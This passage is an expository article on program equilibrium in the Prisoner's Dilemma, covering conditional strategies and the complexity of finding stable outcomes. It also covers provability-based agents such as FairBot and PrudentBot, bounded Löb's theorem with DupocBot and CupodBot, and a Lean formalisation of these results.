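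If guards mention only the opponent's move, each player has four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, match the opponent and mismatch the opponent. The table lists the stable outcomes for every pair of strategies, with player 1's strategy on the left and player 1's move first.

| | Always C | Always D | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always C** | CC | CD | CC | CD |
| **Always D** | DC | DD | DD | DC |
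| **Match** | CC | DD | CC or DD | None |
| **Mismatch** | DC | CD | None | CD or DC |

Twelve of the sixteen pairs have exactly one stable outcome. In the other four, each player's move depends on the other's.

Guards about a player's own move can cause problems even when the opponent's strategy has no conditions. "I cooperate if I defect" has no stable outcome against any opponent. "I cooperate if I cooperate" is consistent with either move, so if both players submit it, all four outcomes are stable.

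Conditions on the other player's future behaviour can make defection self-fulfilling. In a game of two or more rounds, suppose player 1 cooperates until player 2 has defected and defects from then on, while player 2 defects in every round if player 1 defects in any round, past or future. Two outcomes are stable. In one, both players always cooperate. In the other, player 2 always defects and player 1 cooperates once and then defects, because player 2's first defection causes the later defections that justify it. The same two outcomes are stable if player 1 plays tit-for-tat, although van der Hoek and colleagues list only constant cooperation for that pair of strategies.

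With more players, outcomes can be harder to guess. Suppose three of five voters vote yes exactly when a majority does, and the other two vote yes exactly when everyone does. Three outcomes are stable: unanimous yes, unanimous no, and a three-to-two vote in which only the first three vote yes.

### How hard it is to find a stable outcome

Whether a stable outcome exists is decidable, because finite trees have finitely many combinations of paths and a computer can check them all. Checking one proposed outcome takes polynomial time, meaning at most some fixed power of the input size in steps. But a one-shot game with n players and two actions each has 2^n possible outcomes. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether any of them is stable is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly.

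The proof starts from SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. SAT asks whether we can make a formula true by choosing "true" or "false" for each of its variables. The proof turns any such formula into a set of players:

1. For each variable x, add a player with the tree "if I play x, play x; otherwise, do nothing". Both choices justify themselves, so this player can stand for either value of x.
2. Add a checker with the tree "if the formula is false and I play α, do nothing; otherwise, play α".

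If the variable players' choices make the formula true, the checker's guard is false, so the checker plays α and the outcome is stable. If their choices make the formula false, the checker has to do nothing when it plays α and play α when it does nothing, so no stable outcome contains those choices.

Each way of making the formula true therefore corresponds to exactly one stable outcome. The formula "x or y" gives three stable outcomes, and "x and not x" gives none. (The diagram in the 2010 version omits the "not" in front of the formula in the checker's guard. As drawn, stable outcomes would correspond to ways of making the formula false.)

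Because of this exact correspondence, counting the stable outcomes is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly, and counting the ways to make a formula true is as hard as any problem in the class.

The difficulty comes from the number of players. With two players, a computer can try every pair of paths, and the number of pairs is the number of leaves in one tree times the number in the other. This is polynomial in the size of the trees, though the trees grow quickly with the number of rounds. A ten-round tree has 1,024 leaves, so two such trees give about a million pairs.

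### When the outcome is unique

The journal version adds a condition that guarantees exactly one stable outcome. Each player's move in each round counts as a separate decision, and the dependencies between decisions must not form a cycle. A computer can then settle the decisions in order, because everything a guard refers to is already settled when the computer reaches that guard.

Guards that refer only to earlier rounds always meet this condition. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout. If one of them starts by defecting, they take turns defecting.

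But this condition rules out the cooperation that program games are meant to achieve. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, if the arrows form no cycle, at least one player's move is unconditional. If that player always cooperates, the other can defect and earn 4, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Mutual tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either when the game is repeated with a fixed last round. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, but a player who defects only in the last round earns 31.

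The table of sixteen pairs leads to the same conclusion. Four pairs can produce mutual cooperation, and in three of them at least one player always cooperates, so the other gains by switching to "always defect". In the fourth, both players match, and mutual defection is also a stable outcome.

### Which outcome do the players get?

An outcome is a fixed point if feeding its moves into the guards makes the trees return the same moves. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the approach doesn't give an algorithm for choosing actions.

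The journal version had already replied to this kind of complaint, arguing that a game can also have no Nash equilibrium, one, or several, and that nobody thinks this makes Nash equilibrium an inappropriate concept. I don't think this comparison answers the objection.

Players in an ordinary game with two equilibria still choose their own actions, but in a program game the submitted strategies have to produce the actions, and two matching trees do not determine which actions to play.

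Without a rule for choosing, we can't even say whether two matching trees are in equilibrium:

- If the rule picks mutual defection, each player earns 1, and a player who switches to "always cooperate" earns 3.
- If a coin toss decides, each earns 2 on average, and the same switch again pays 3.
- If the rule picks mutual cooperation, each earns 3. Switching to "always defect" pays 1, and switching to "always cooperate" still pays 3. Switching to "mismatch" leaves no stable outcome, so the rule must also set a payoff of at most 3 for that case.

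Later work supplies such rules. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) uses the stable outcome that every player likes best. If there isn't one, everyone gets 0, which is no more than any payoff in the base game. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025), each player counts on their own favourite stable outcome and treats having no stable outcome as worse than anything else. A pair is an equilibrium only if all players have the same favourite. Under both rules, two matching trees are in equilibrium with mutual cooperation, but two mismatching trees are not in equilibrium, because each player prefers the outcome in which the other cooperates.

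For two players, both papers prove a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's, in which equilibria can produce exactly those combinations of actions that give each player at least what they could guarantee by a fixed action. With four or more players, equilibria can produce *every* combination of actions, however bad for some of the players. This is because the other players' conditions can contradict one another as soon as anyone deviates, so any deviation leads to the case with no stable outcome. The equilibrium therefore depends on the penalty that the rule imposes from outside in that case.

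A narrower language avoids the problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gudmundsson and Hougaard point out that a stable outcome always exists if no player responds to more cooperation with less. This condition excludes "mismatch" and leaves the other three strategies. A referee can then start from mutual cooperation and apply both strategies repeatedly until the moves stop changing. Two matching players stay at mutual cooperation. If a matching player meets one who always defects, the moves go from CC to CD and then to DD. Every pair now has a definite outcome, but it also depends on where the referee starts. Two matching players would stay at mutual defection if the referee started there.

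The devices of Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle because they respond to each other rather than to actions. If the two shops promise to undercut each other's *advertised* price of $500, both charge $450. Barasz and colleagues keep conditions about behaviour, but their agents check whether the opponent's cooperation is provable rather than whether it is true, and such conditions have only one fixed point.

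## Agents that act on what they can prove

FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that the opponent cooperates with it. PA can express claims about agents and proofs because numbers can encode the text of both. FairBot's definition can mention FairBot because the diagonal lemma lets a formula refer to itself.

If everything PA proves is true, FairBot is unexploitable, because it only cooperates when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates too.

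### Why FairBot is not a program

The obvious way to implement FairBot is to go through all texts in order of length and check whether each one is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates. If such a proof exists, the search finds it and the program cooperates; otherwise, the search never ends. Against DefectBot, the program runs forever, because it could defect only after establishing that no proof of any length exists.

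No program can compute FairBot's action against every opponent. The earlier program T runs some program a on an input x and then cooperates. If a halts on x, the steps of the run give a proof in PA that T cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with T. If a never halts on x, T never cooperates, so PA has no proof that it does, and FairBot defects. A program that always computed FairBot's action would therefore solve the halting problem.

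Barasz and colleagues define agents as formulas of arithmetic instead. An agent X is a formula with one free variable. Replacing the variable with the number that encodes another agent Y gives a statement X(Y). X cooperates with Y if this statement is true and defects if it is false. Every pair of agents then has an outcome, even if no algorithm can find it. (Limiting the length of the proofs turns FairBot back into a program.)

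### Löb's theorem

Let □P be the arithmetical statement that PA proves P. If P is "FairBot cooperates with its copy", FairBot's definition gives □P → P: if PA proves that FairBot cooperates, it cooperates. This seems to leave both mutual cooperation and mutual defection possible. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the matter:

**If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.**

By the theorem, PA proves □P → P only for statements P that it proves anyway. This is surprising because □P → P means only that P is true if PA proves it, and one might expect PA to prove that for every P. Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent. As Levine notes, this case of the theorem is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

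The proof needs three facts about PA:

- If PA proves A, it proves □A.
- PA proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
- PA proves □A → □□A.

Now suppose that PA proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "□L → P".

1. PA proves L → (□L → P). By the first two facts, it also proves □L → (□□L → □P).
2. By the third fact, □L implies □□L, so PA proves □L → □P.
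3. Since PA proves □P → P, it also proves □L → P.
4. This is equivalent to L, so PA proves L and therefore □L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give P.

### Two FairBots

The theorem immediately implies that FairBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. They also give a version of the proof for two FairBots with different source code.

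Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". By the agents' definitions, □B → A and □A → B. If PA proves "A and B", then it proves A and proves B, so both are true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B", so both agents cooperate.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems. For example, one can use PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent, and the other PA with an added axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. They still cooperate, because each system can prove everything that PA proves. But the second FairBot is not safe, because its extra axiom is false. It would cooperate with an agent that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction, even though that agent always defects.

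Two FairBots are also in equilibrium, because a player could only earn more than 3 by exploiting a FairBot.

### Modal agents

We can find the outcomes of many other matches without writing a proof in PA by using Gödel–Löb logic (GL), a simple logic of provability. Its formulas contain variables, ⊥, "not", "and", "or", "if–then" and □, but no numbers. Besides the ordinary rules of logic, GL has the first two facts above and a version of Löb's theorem, □(□P → P) → □P. If GL proves a formula, PA proves every statement we get by replacing the formula's variables with statements of arithmetic.

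A modal agent is an agent whose action is fixed by a formula of this logic. More precisely, X is a modal agent if there are a formula φ and simpler modal agents Y₁, ..., Yₙ such that PA proves, for every opponent Z,

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), ..., Z(Yₙ)).

Every variable in the agent's formula φ must be inside a □, so the agent can respond only to what is provable about its opponent. An agent has rank 0 if its formula refers to no simpler agents. Otherwise, its rank must be higher than theirs, which prevents an endless chain of references. FairBot has rank 0, and its formula is □Z(FairBot). CooperateBot, whose formula is always true, and DefectBot, whose formula is always false, also have rank 0.

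When every reference to the actions is inside a □, GL's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point, up to provable equivalence, so every match has exactly one outcome. Without the □, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fixed points when both players use the condition "I cooperate if you do".

### Computing a match world by world

GL is decidable because each formula it can't prove is false somewhere in a finite structure of worlds, and the formula's length limits how many worlds we need to check. Each world assigns true or false to every formula, and some worlds are accessible from others. □P is true at a world if P is true at every world accessible from it. If world v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is also accessible from w. No world is accessible from itself. In *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2021)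 used the theorem prover HOL Light to formalise the proof that GL is complete.

A match between two modal agents has no free variables left, so a single chain of worlds is enough. Number them 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let each world see all those with lower numbers. World 0 sees nothing, so □P is true there for every P, even for ⊥. We can now compute the match as follows:

1. In world 0, set every statement of the form □P to true, and use the agents' formulas to find their actions.
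2. In each later world, set □P to true if P is true in all earlier worlds, and find the actions again.
3. Stop when two neighbouring worlds agree on every statement of the form □P. The actions in the later world are the outcome.

The procedure always stops because □P can change only once, from true to false. If the match involves m such statements, two neighbouring worlds must agree on all of them by world m + 1, and nothing changes after that. Barasz and colleagues report that two of them wrote a program that finds outcomes without searching through proofs.

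Two FairBots cooperate with each other in world 0. In world 1, each cooperates again because the other has cooperated in every earlier world, and the same is true of all later worlds.

FairBot's action against DefectBot changes after world 0. In world 0, □DefectBot(FairBot) is true because there are no earlier worlds, so FairBot cooperates. From world 1 onward, □DefectBot(FairBot) is false because DefectBot defected in world 0, so FairBot defects. The outcome is mutual defection.

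The early worlds show which systems can prove the outcome of a match. PA proves a statement about the match if it is true in every world. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and it proves whatever is true from world 1 on. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and it proves whatever is true from world 2 on. PA therefore cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot's defection depends on PA being consistent. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the post's author recalls being surprised that such an obvious result needs this assumption.

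### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which earns it 3 when defecting would earn 4. PrudentBot avoids this with a second test. It cooperates with an opponent Z if and only if

- PA proves that Z cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that Z defects against DefectBot.

In the language of GL, the second test is □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)), where ¬ means "not" and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot. The table shows the first agent's action in each world.

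| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against itself | C | C | C |

CooperateBot always passes the first test but fails the second, because it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot starts defecting in world 2, because world 1 is the first world where PA counts as consistent and the test results in each world depend only on earlier worlds. PrudentBot earns 4 and CooperateBot earns 0.

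FairBot passes the second test because it defects against DefectBot from world 1 on, so PA+1 can prove that it defects. PrudentBot passes for the same reason. In both matches, each agent then cooperates exactly when the other's cooperation is provable, as with two FairBots, so both cooperate.

If the second test used PA instead of PA+1, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against its own copies. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with DefectBot in world 0, so PA can't prove that either of them defects against it. Duclaux and colleagues explain that the test requires a proof that the opponent's search for a proof in PA fails, and PA can't prove this without assuming its own consistency.

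Even PA+1 is too weak for PrudentBot's second test against some opponents. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copies, but it cooperates with DefectBot in world 1 and defects only from world 2 on. It therefore fails the second test, so PrudentBot and this agent defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues point out that a stronger system in the second test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe. PA+2 is enough for this agent.

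PrudentBot has to refer to a third agent, such as DefectBot, to provably cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if PA proves that a rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because a rank-0 agent considers only what its opponent does against it. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, so the agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

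Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot on the grounds that many things in the world behave like it without being owed anything. In their deliberately silly example, a cold virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody repays it by infecting their friends. FairBot and PrudentBot, however, give each other no reason to defect. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* observes that this pairing is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that the players can't improve on it even by changing their agents together.

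### Why no modal agent is best

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but no agent does at least as well as every other agent against every opponent. This is because for any agent X, there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X.

That opponent might seem unfair because it has to recognise X. Modal agents can also punish one another for reasonable behaviour. For example, TrollBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot each earn 1. Barasz and colleagues show that whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

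Another obstacle is that each modal agent looks only a limited distance along the chain. For each whole number K, Barasz and colleagues define an agent called WaitFairBot, which defects against everyone in worlds 0 to K. In later worlds, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated in every earlier world from K on.

Barasz and colleagues state, without giving the full proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough. A short argument uses the chain of worlds. Suppose an agent X defects against DefectBot from world n on, and K is larger than n. WaitFairBot acts like DefectBot up to world K, so X defects against it in world K. This defection is visible from every later world, so WaitFairBot never cooperates with X. CooperateBot, however, earns 3 against every WaitFairBot.

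These results rule out the simplest definitions of "best", but a weaker definition might work. Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough in practice, since agents like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they have no formal version of this argument.

### What the restriction excludes

Modal agents can't inspect their opponents' text. If Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that two agents act alike against everyone, every modal agent treats them the same. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it distinguishes its exact copy from a reworded version with the same behaviour.

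Leaving out text-reading agents makes some modal agents look safer than they are. JustBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents, it does what FairBot does, so none of them can exploit it. But an agent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot.

Two agents can also act alike even when PA can't prove that they do. Suppose CautiousBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA is consistent and FairBot cooperates with that opponent. PA is consistent, so CautiousBot always does what FairBot does. But PA can't prove that CautiousBot ever cooperates, because PA would then prove its own consistency. FairBot therefore defects against CautiousBot, while CautiousBot cooperates with FairBot and earns 0. So FairBot has the same weakness as unexploitable programs that always answer, even with no limit on its proofs.

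The restriction also excludes agents whose actions no system in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on can settle. Barasz and colleagues give the example of an agent that cooperates if and only if PA+ω, the system that combines the axioms of all these systems, is consistent. If PA+ω is consistent, no system in the series can prove that the agent cooperates. Some system in the series always proves the outcome of a match between modal agents, because the outcome stops changing at some world n, and PA+n then proves it.

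### Definable contracts

*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) allows a much wider class of agents. Each player submits a contract, which is a formula of arithmetic that takes the numbers encoding the players' contracts and determines which actions that player may choose. The formula can refer to all whole numbers at once, so it can define functions that no program computes. FairBot can be written as such a contract, because "some number encodes a proof that the opponent cooperates" is a formula of arithmetic.

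Peters and Szentes considered using programs instead, but programs may fail to halt, and allowing only programs that always halt seemed arbitrary to them. They therefore used a larger class than the computable functions, one in which every contract has a definite result.

Peters and Szentes prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for players who have complete information and don't randomise, with threat points that allow only fixed actions. The contracts in their proof also punish any single player who submits an unexpected text, and they acknowledge that a program could carry out these contracts.

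Peters and Szentes want players to be able to work out for themselves what their contracts require, but the wider class includes contracts for which this is not always possible. For example, the contract "cooperate if program a halts on input x, otherwise defect" always requires a definite action, yet no method can find that action for every a and x.

They also see an advantage in contracts that respond to another contract's behaviour instead of its wording. Their example cooperates with every contract that describes the same function as some fixed contract c, and they call it obviously definable. This is wrong if the contract has to recognise every equivalent wording. Take any statement S of arithmetic and write a contract that acts like c if S is true and does the opposite if S is false. This contract is equivalent to c exactly when S is true. A formula that defined the set of all contracts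 equivalent to c would therefore define truth for the whole of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this. The contract is definable if it only has to cooperate when PA *proves* the equivalence, but it then misses equivalences that PA can't prove, just as FairBot fails to recognise CautiousBot.

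## Proof search with a length limit

FairBot's search for a proof may never end, so FairBot is not a program. Limiting the proof's length fixes this. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", goes through every text of up to k symbols and checks whether it is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k). It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. There are finitely many such texts and checking each one takes finite time, so DupocBot(k) halts against every opponent, even one that never halts.

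Critch and colleagues also study the reverse rule, CupodBot(k), named for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent defects against it, and cooperates otherwise.

Suppose the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Then DupocBot(k), like FairBot, is unexploitable for every k, and CupodBot(k) never defects against a cooperator. But a defector can exploit CupodBot(k) if k is too small. Ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects, so CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot and earns 0. CupodBot(10⁹) defects, because a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, are more than enough for the proof. When k is too small, DupocBot(k) defects even against CooperateBot. Many results about these programs therefore hold only for large k, meaning for every k above some threshold.

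### Why two DupocBots cooperate

DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy only if it finds a proof that the copy cooperates, and the copy follows the same rule. It seems that such a proof would have to describe a search that finds a proof, which describes another search, and so on, so that it could not fit in k symbols. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, and around 95% predicted that the search would end without a proof and both would defect.

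Both cooperate when k is large. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot's rule looks more generous. These results follow from a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Andrew Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k symbols, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". In the form needed here, the theorem is:

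**If the system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it also proves that p(k) holds for every k above some threshold.**

The proof system has to meet four conditions:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations within proofs.
- If a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that this proof exists in at most e·n symbols, where e is a constant.

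DupocBot satisfies the theorem's premise. If some proof of at most k symbols shows that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates. The system can prove this for all k at once, so by the theorem it also proves that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy for every large k.

That last proof has a fixed length and covers every large k. Adapting it to a particular k adds a few lines that contain the number k. Doubling k adds only one binary digit, so the proof fits within k symbols once k is large enough. The proof uses only the fact that the search finds any proof that is short enough, so it doesn't have to retrace the search step by step.

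The proof of the theorem follows the same plan as the proof of Löb's theorem, but keeps track of lengths:

1. The diagonal lemma provides a statement L(k) that the system proves equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k)".
2. Suppose L(k) has such a proof. The system can prove that this proof exists in at most e√k symbols. Combining the two gives a proof of p(k) with about (1 + e)√k symbols, plus a multiple of log k. For large k, this is less than k.
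3. By the premise, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. So if L(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k) is true. This is exactly what L(k) states, so the system has now proved L(k) for every large k, in a single proof of fixed length.
4. Adapting this proof to a particular k takes roughly log k more symbols. For large k, L(k) therefore does have a proof of at most √k symbols, and p(k) follows.

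The two programs don't need the same text or the same limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* lets each program search for a proof of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols that its opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's text. The extra G(ℓ) symbols are needed because the opponent's own limit might be a number so long that writing it down would use up all k symbols. Under the conditions above, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. Any two programs that provably cooperate whenever such a proof exists will then cooperate with each other if both limits are large enough.

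Randomised programs can cooperate in this way too. Critch and colleagues consider a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If q is at least one half and k is large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9.

### The cost of an exhaustive search

Critch and colleagues give Python code that tries every string of printable characters in order. Python defines 100 printable characters, so there are about 100^k strings of up to k characters. For k = 10 that is 10²⁰ strings, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years. A proof that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 characters.

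The theorem doesn't depend on the order in which a program tries the strings. If both DupocBots try the right proof first, they cooperate within a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with a well-guided search could run on an ordinary computer, and leave building them as an open problem.

A good search order only helps if a proof exists. Against DefectBot, DupocBot(k) has to reject every string within the length limit before it defects. A programmer could shorten some of these searches by also looking for a proof that the opponent defects, since a sound system can't prove both cooperation and defection. But for some opponents, there may be no short proof of either.

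### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that, at least for large k, DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k) while CupodBot(k) cooperates. The two programs' rules differ only in that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, which suggests that the programs must act in opposite ways. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it would have to be the one that defects. But Critch and colleagues noted that this argument has a gap, because the proof checker that both programs use might not treat the two actions alike. A statement about cooperation could then have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about defection.

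In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by specifying a proof system, S, that treats the actions alike. S consists of Peano Arithmetic, two constants that stand for the actions, and an axiom that one of the constants is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Swap the two constants throughout any proof in S. The result is still a valid proof and has the same length.
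2. Swap the two actions throughout DupocBot(k), including in the statement it tries to prove. The result is CupodBot(k).
3. If we swap the actions in both players' programs, each search succeeds exactly when it did before, by step 1. Both players' actions are therefore reversed.
4. Swapping the actions in DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) just exchanges the two programs. So whatever DupocBot(k) plays in this match, CupodBot(k) must play the opposite.
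5. DupocBot(k) never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates.

With our payoffs, DupocBot earns 4 and CupodBot earns 0. The result holds for every k, not only large ones, because no step in the argument depends on how long a proof is.

Step 3 needs care because statements in S refer to a program by a number that encodes its text. Swapping the constants would leave a number written in the usual way unchanged, so the statement would still be about the original program. Duclaux and colleagues therefore write the number as an expression that contains the two constants, so that swapping them gives the number of the swapped program.

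The result is proved for S, but a system that encoded the two actions differently might not have this symmetry, and the original gap would then return.

### Checking the results by computer

Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months and produced roughly 159,000 lines of code. They designed the definitions and theorem statements, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. A reader who trusts Lean and the underlying logic library needs to check only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean.

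About 96,000 of these lines prove a weaker form of the fourth condition for the bounded theorem. Critch and colleagues had assumed that proving the existence of an n-symbol proof takes a number of symbols proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a bound that grows like n¹⁶. With this bound, two DupocBots still cooperate at large k, but the argument above has to replace √k with something much smaller, such as (log₂ k)². Step 2 then needs (log₂ k)³² to be less than k, which, ignoring constant factors, requires k to be greater than 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

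The true threshold may be far lower, since this figure comes from one way of proving the theorem. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists but don't calculate it, and Levine lists finding an explicit one as an open problem.

The same methods settle another match that Critch and colleagues had left open, between DupocBot and DIMCID(k). DIMCID(k) defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k it defects against everyone, correcting Critch and colleagues' claim that it cooperates with CooperateBot. "If I cooperate, the opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID defects, because the "if" part is then false. A short enough proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove this statement and make DIMCID defect. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists. DupocBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates,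 so both defect.

For another open match, Duclaux and colleagues could only narrow down the answer. CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Its match with CupodBot(k) has three possible outcomes:

- If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate.
- If only CupodBot finds its proof, both defect.
- If neither finds one, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

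Which of these happens depends on how long it takes to prove that a search fails.

### Proving that a search failed

When a search for a proof of at most k symbols fails, the proof system can always prove that it failed by checking every text of up to that length, but that proof is vastly longer than k symbols. A shorter proof might exist, but Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that it can't always fit within k symbols. AntiBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

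If AntiBot found a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its copy, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do this, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols. So when a search fails, there isn't always a proof of at most k symbols showing what the program does next.

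This affects matches in which one program acts only because its search failed. CupodTrollBot(k) looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's text is exactly that of CupodBot(k). It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. DupocBot(k)'s text differs from CupodBot(k)'s, so the search always fails against DupocBot(k), and CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates for every k.

DupocBot(k) then needs a proof, at most k symbols long, that CupodTrollBot cooperates. If it finds one, both programs earn 3. If not, DupocBot defects and earns 4, while CupodTrollBot earns 0. Nobody knows which outcome occurs for large k.

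The difficulty is that such a proof would also show that S is consistent up to a certain length. Once S has proved a contradiction, it can prove anything in a few more lines, including that DupocBot's text is CupodBot's. So if S had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, CupodTrollBot's search would succeed and the bot would defect. A proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates therefore yields, with a little extra work, a proof that S has no contradiction of up to about k symbols. This second proof would be only about k symbols long.

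Duclaux and colleagues call the question of whether such short proofs exist the bounded consistency problem. The known lower and upper bounds on proof length are far apart. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews a lower bound by Harvey Friedman, who showed that a system's shortest proof that it has no contradiction of length n takes at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. Friedman's argument uses a statement that means "I have no proof of at most n symbols", much like AntiBot's. Pudlák had earlier proved an upper bound, polynomial in n, that covers Peano Arithmetic. The open matches need a proof of about n symbols, so even an upper bound of 2n would not settle them.

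The proofs may have to be much longer if the opponent searches in a stronger system than DupocBot's own. One way to get a stronger system is to add the axiom that the original system is consistent, which turns Peano Arithmetic into PA+1. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes Pudlák's conjecture that no polynomial in n bounds the length of the original system's proofs that the stronger one is consistent up to length n. Proving the conjecture would be very hard, because it would also prove P ≠ NP.

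The same problem affects PrudentBot's test of whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. The version without length limits uses PA+1 for this test. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with a length limit exists. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that gives both of PrudentBot's tests the same limit k, and for large k it exploits CooperateBot as intended. But whether it cooperates with DupocBot(k), or even with copies of itself, depends on the bounded consistency problem.

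### Equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues also worked out which of these programs players would choose if they had only eight options. Their payoffs are each one point lower than ours, which doesn't affect the equilibria. Five of the programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and ProbeBot (which they call TitForTatBot). The other three run their opponents against test programs:

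- DBot runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or MirrorBot.

The outcomes of two pairs, DupocBot against DBot and DupocBot against EBot, depend on the bounded consistency problem. The main analysis assumes that DupocBot doesn't find the proofs it needs, so it defects while the opponent cooperates.

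Players can also choose their programs at random, which gives infinitely many equilibria. All of them are blends of 21 extreme equilibria, which form three connected groups, or components. In each component, either player can use any of the strategies listed below.

| Component | Strategies | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot; 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot; 1/3 DupocBot and 2/3 ProbeBot; 2/3 CooperateBot, 1/9 DupocBot and 2/9 ProbeBot | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1 |
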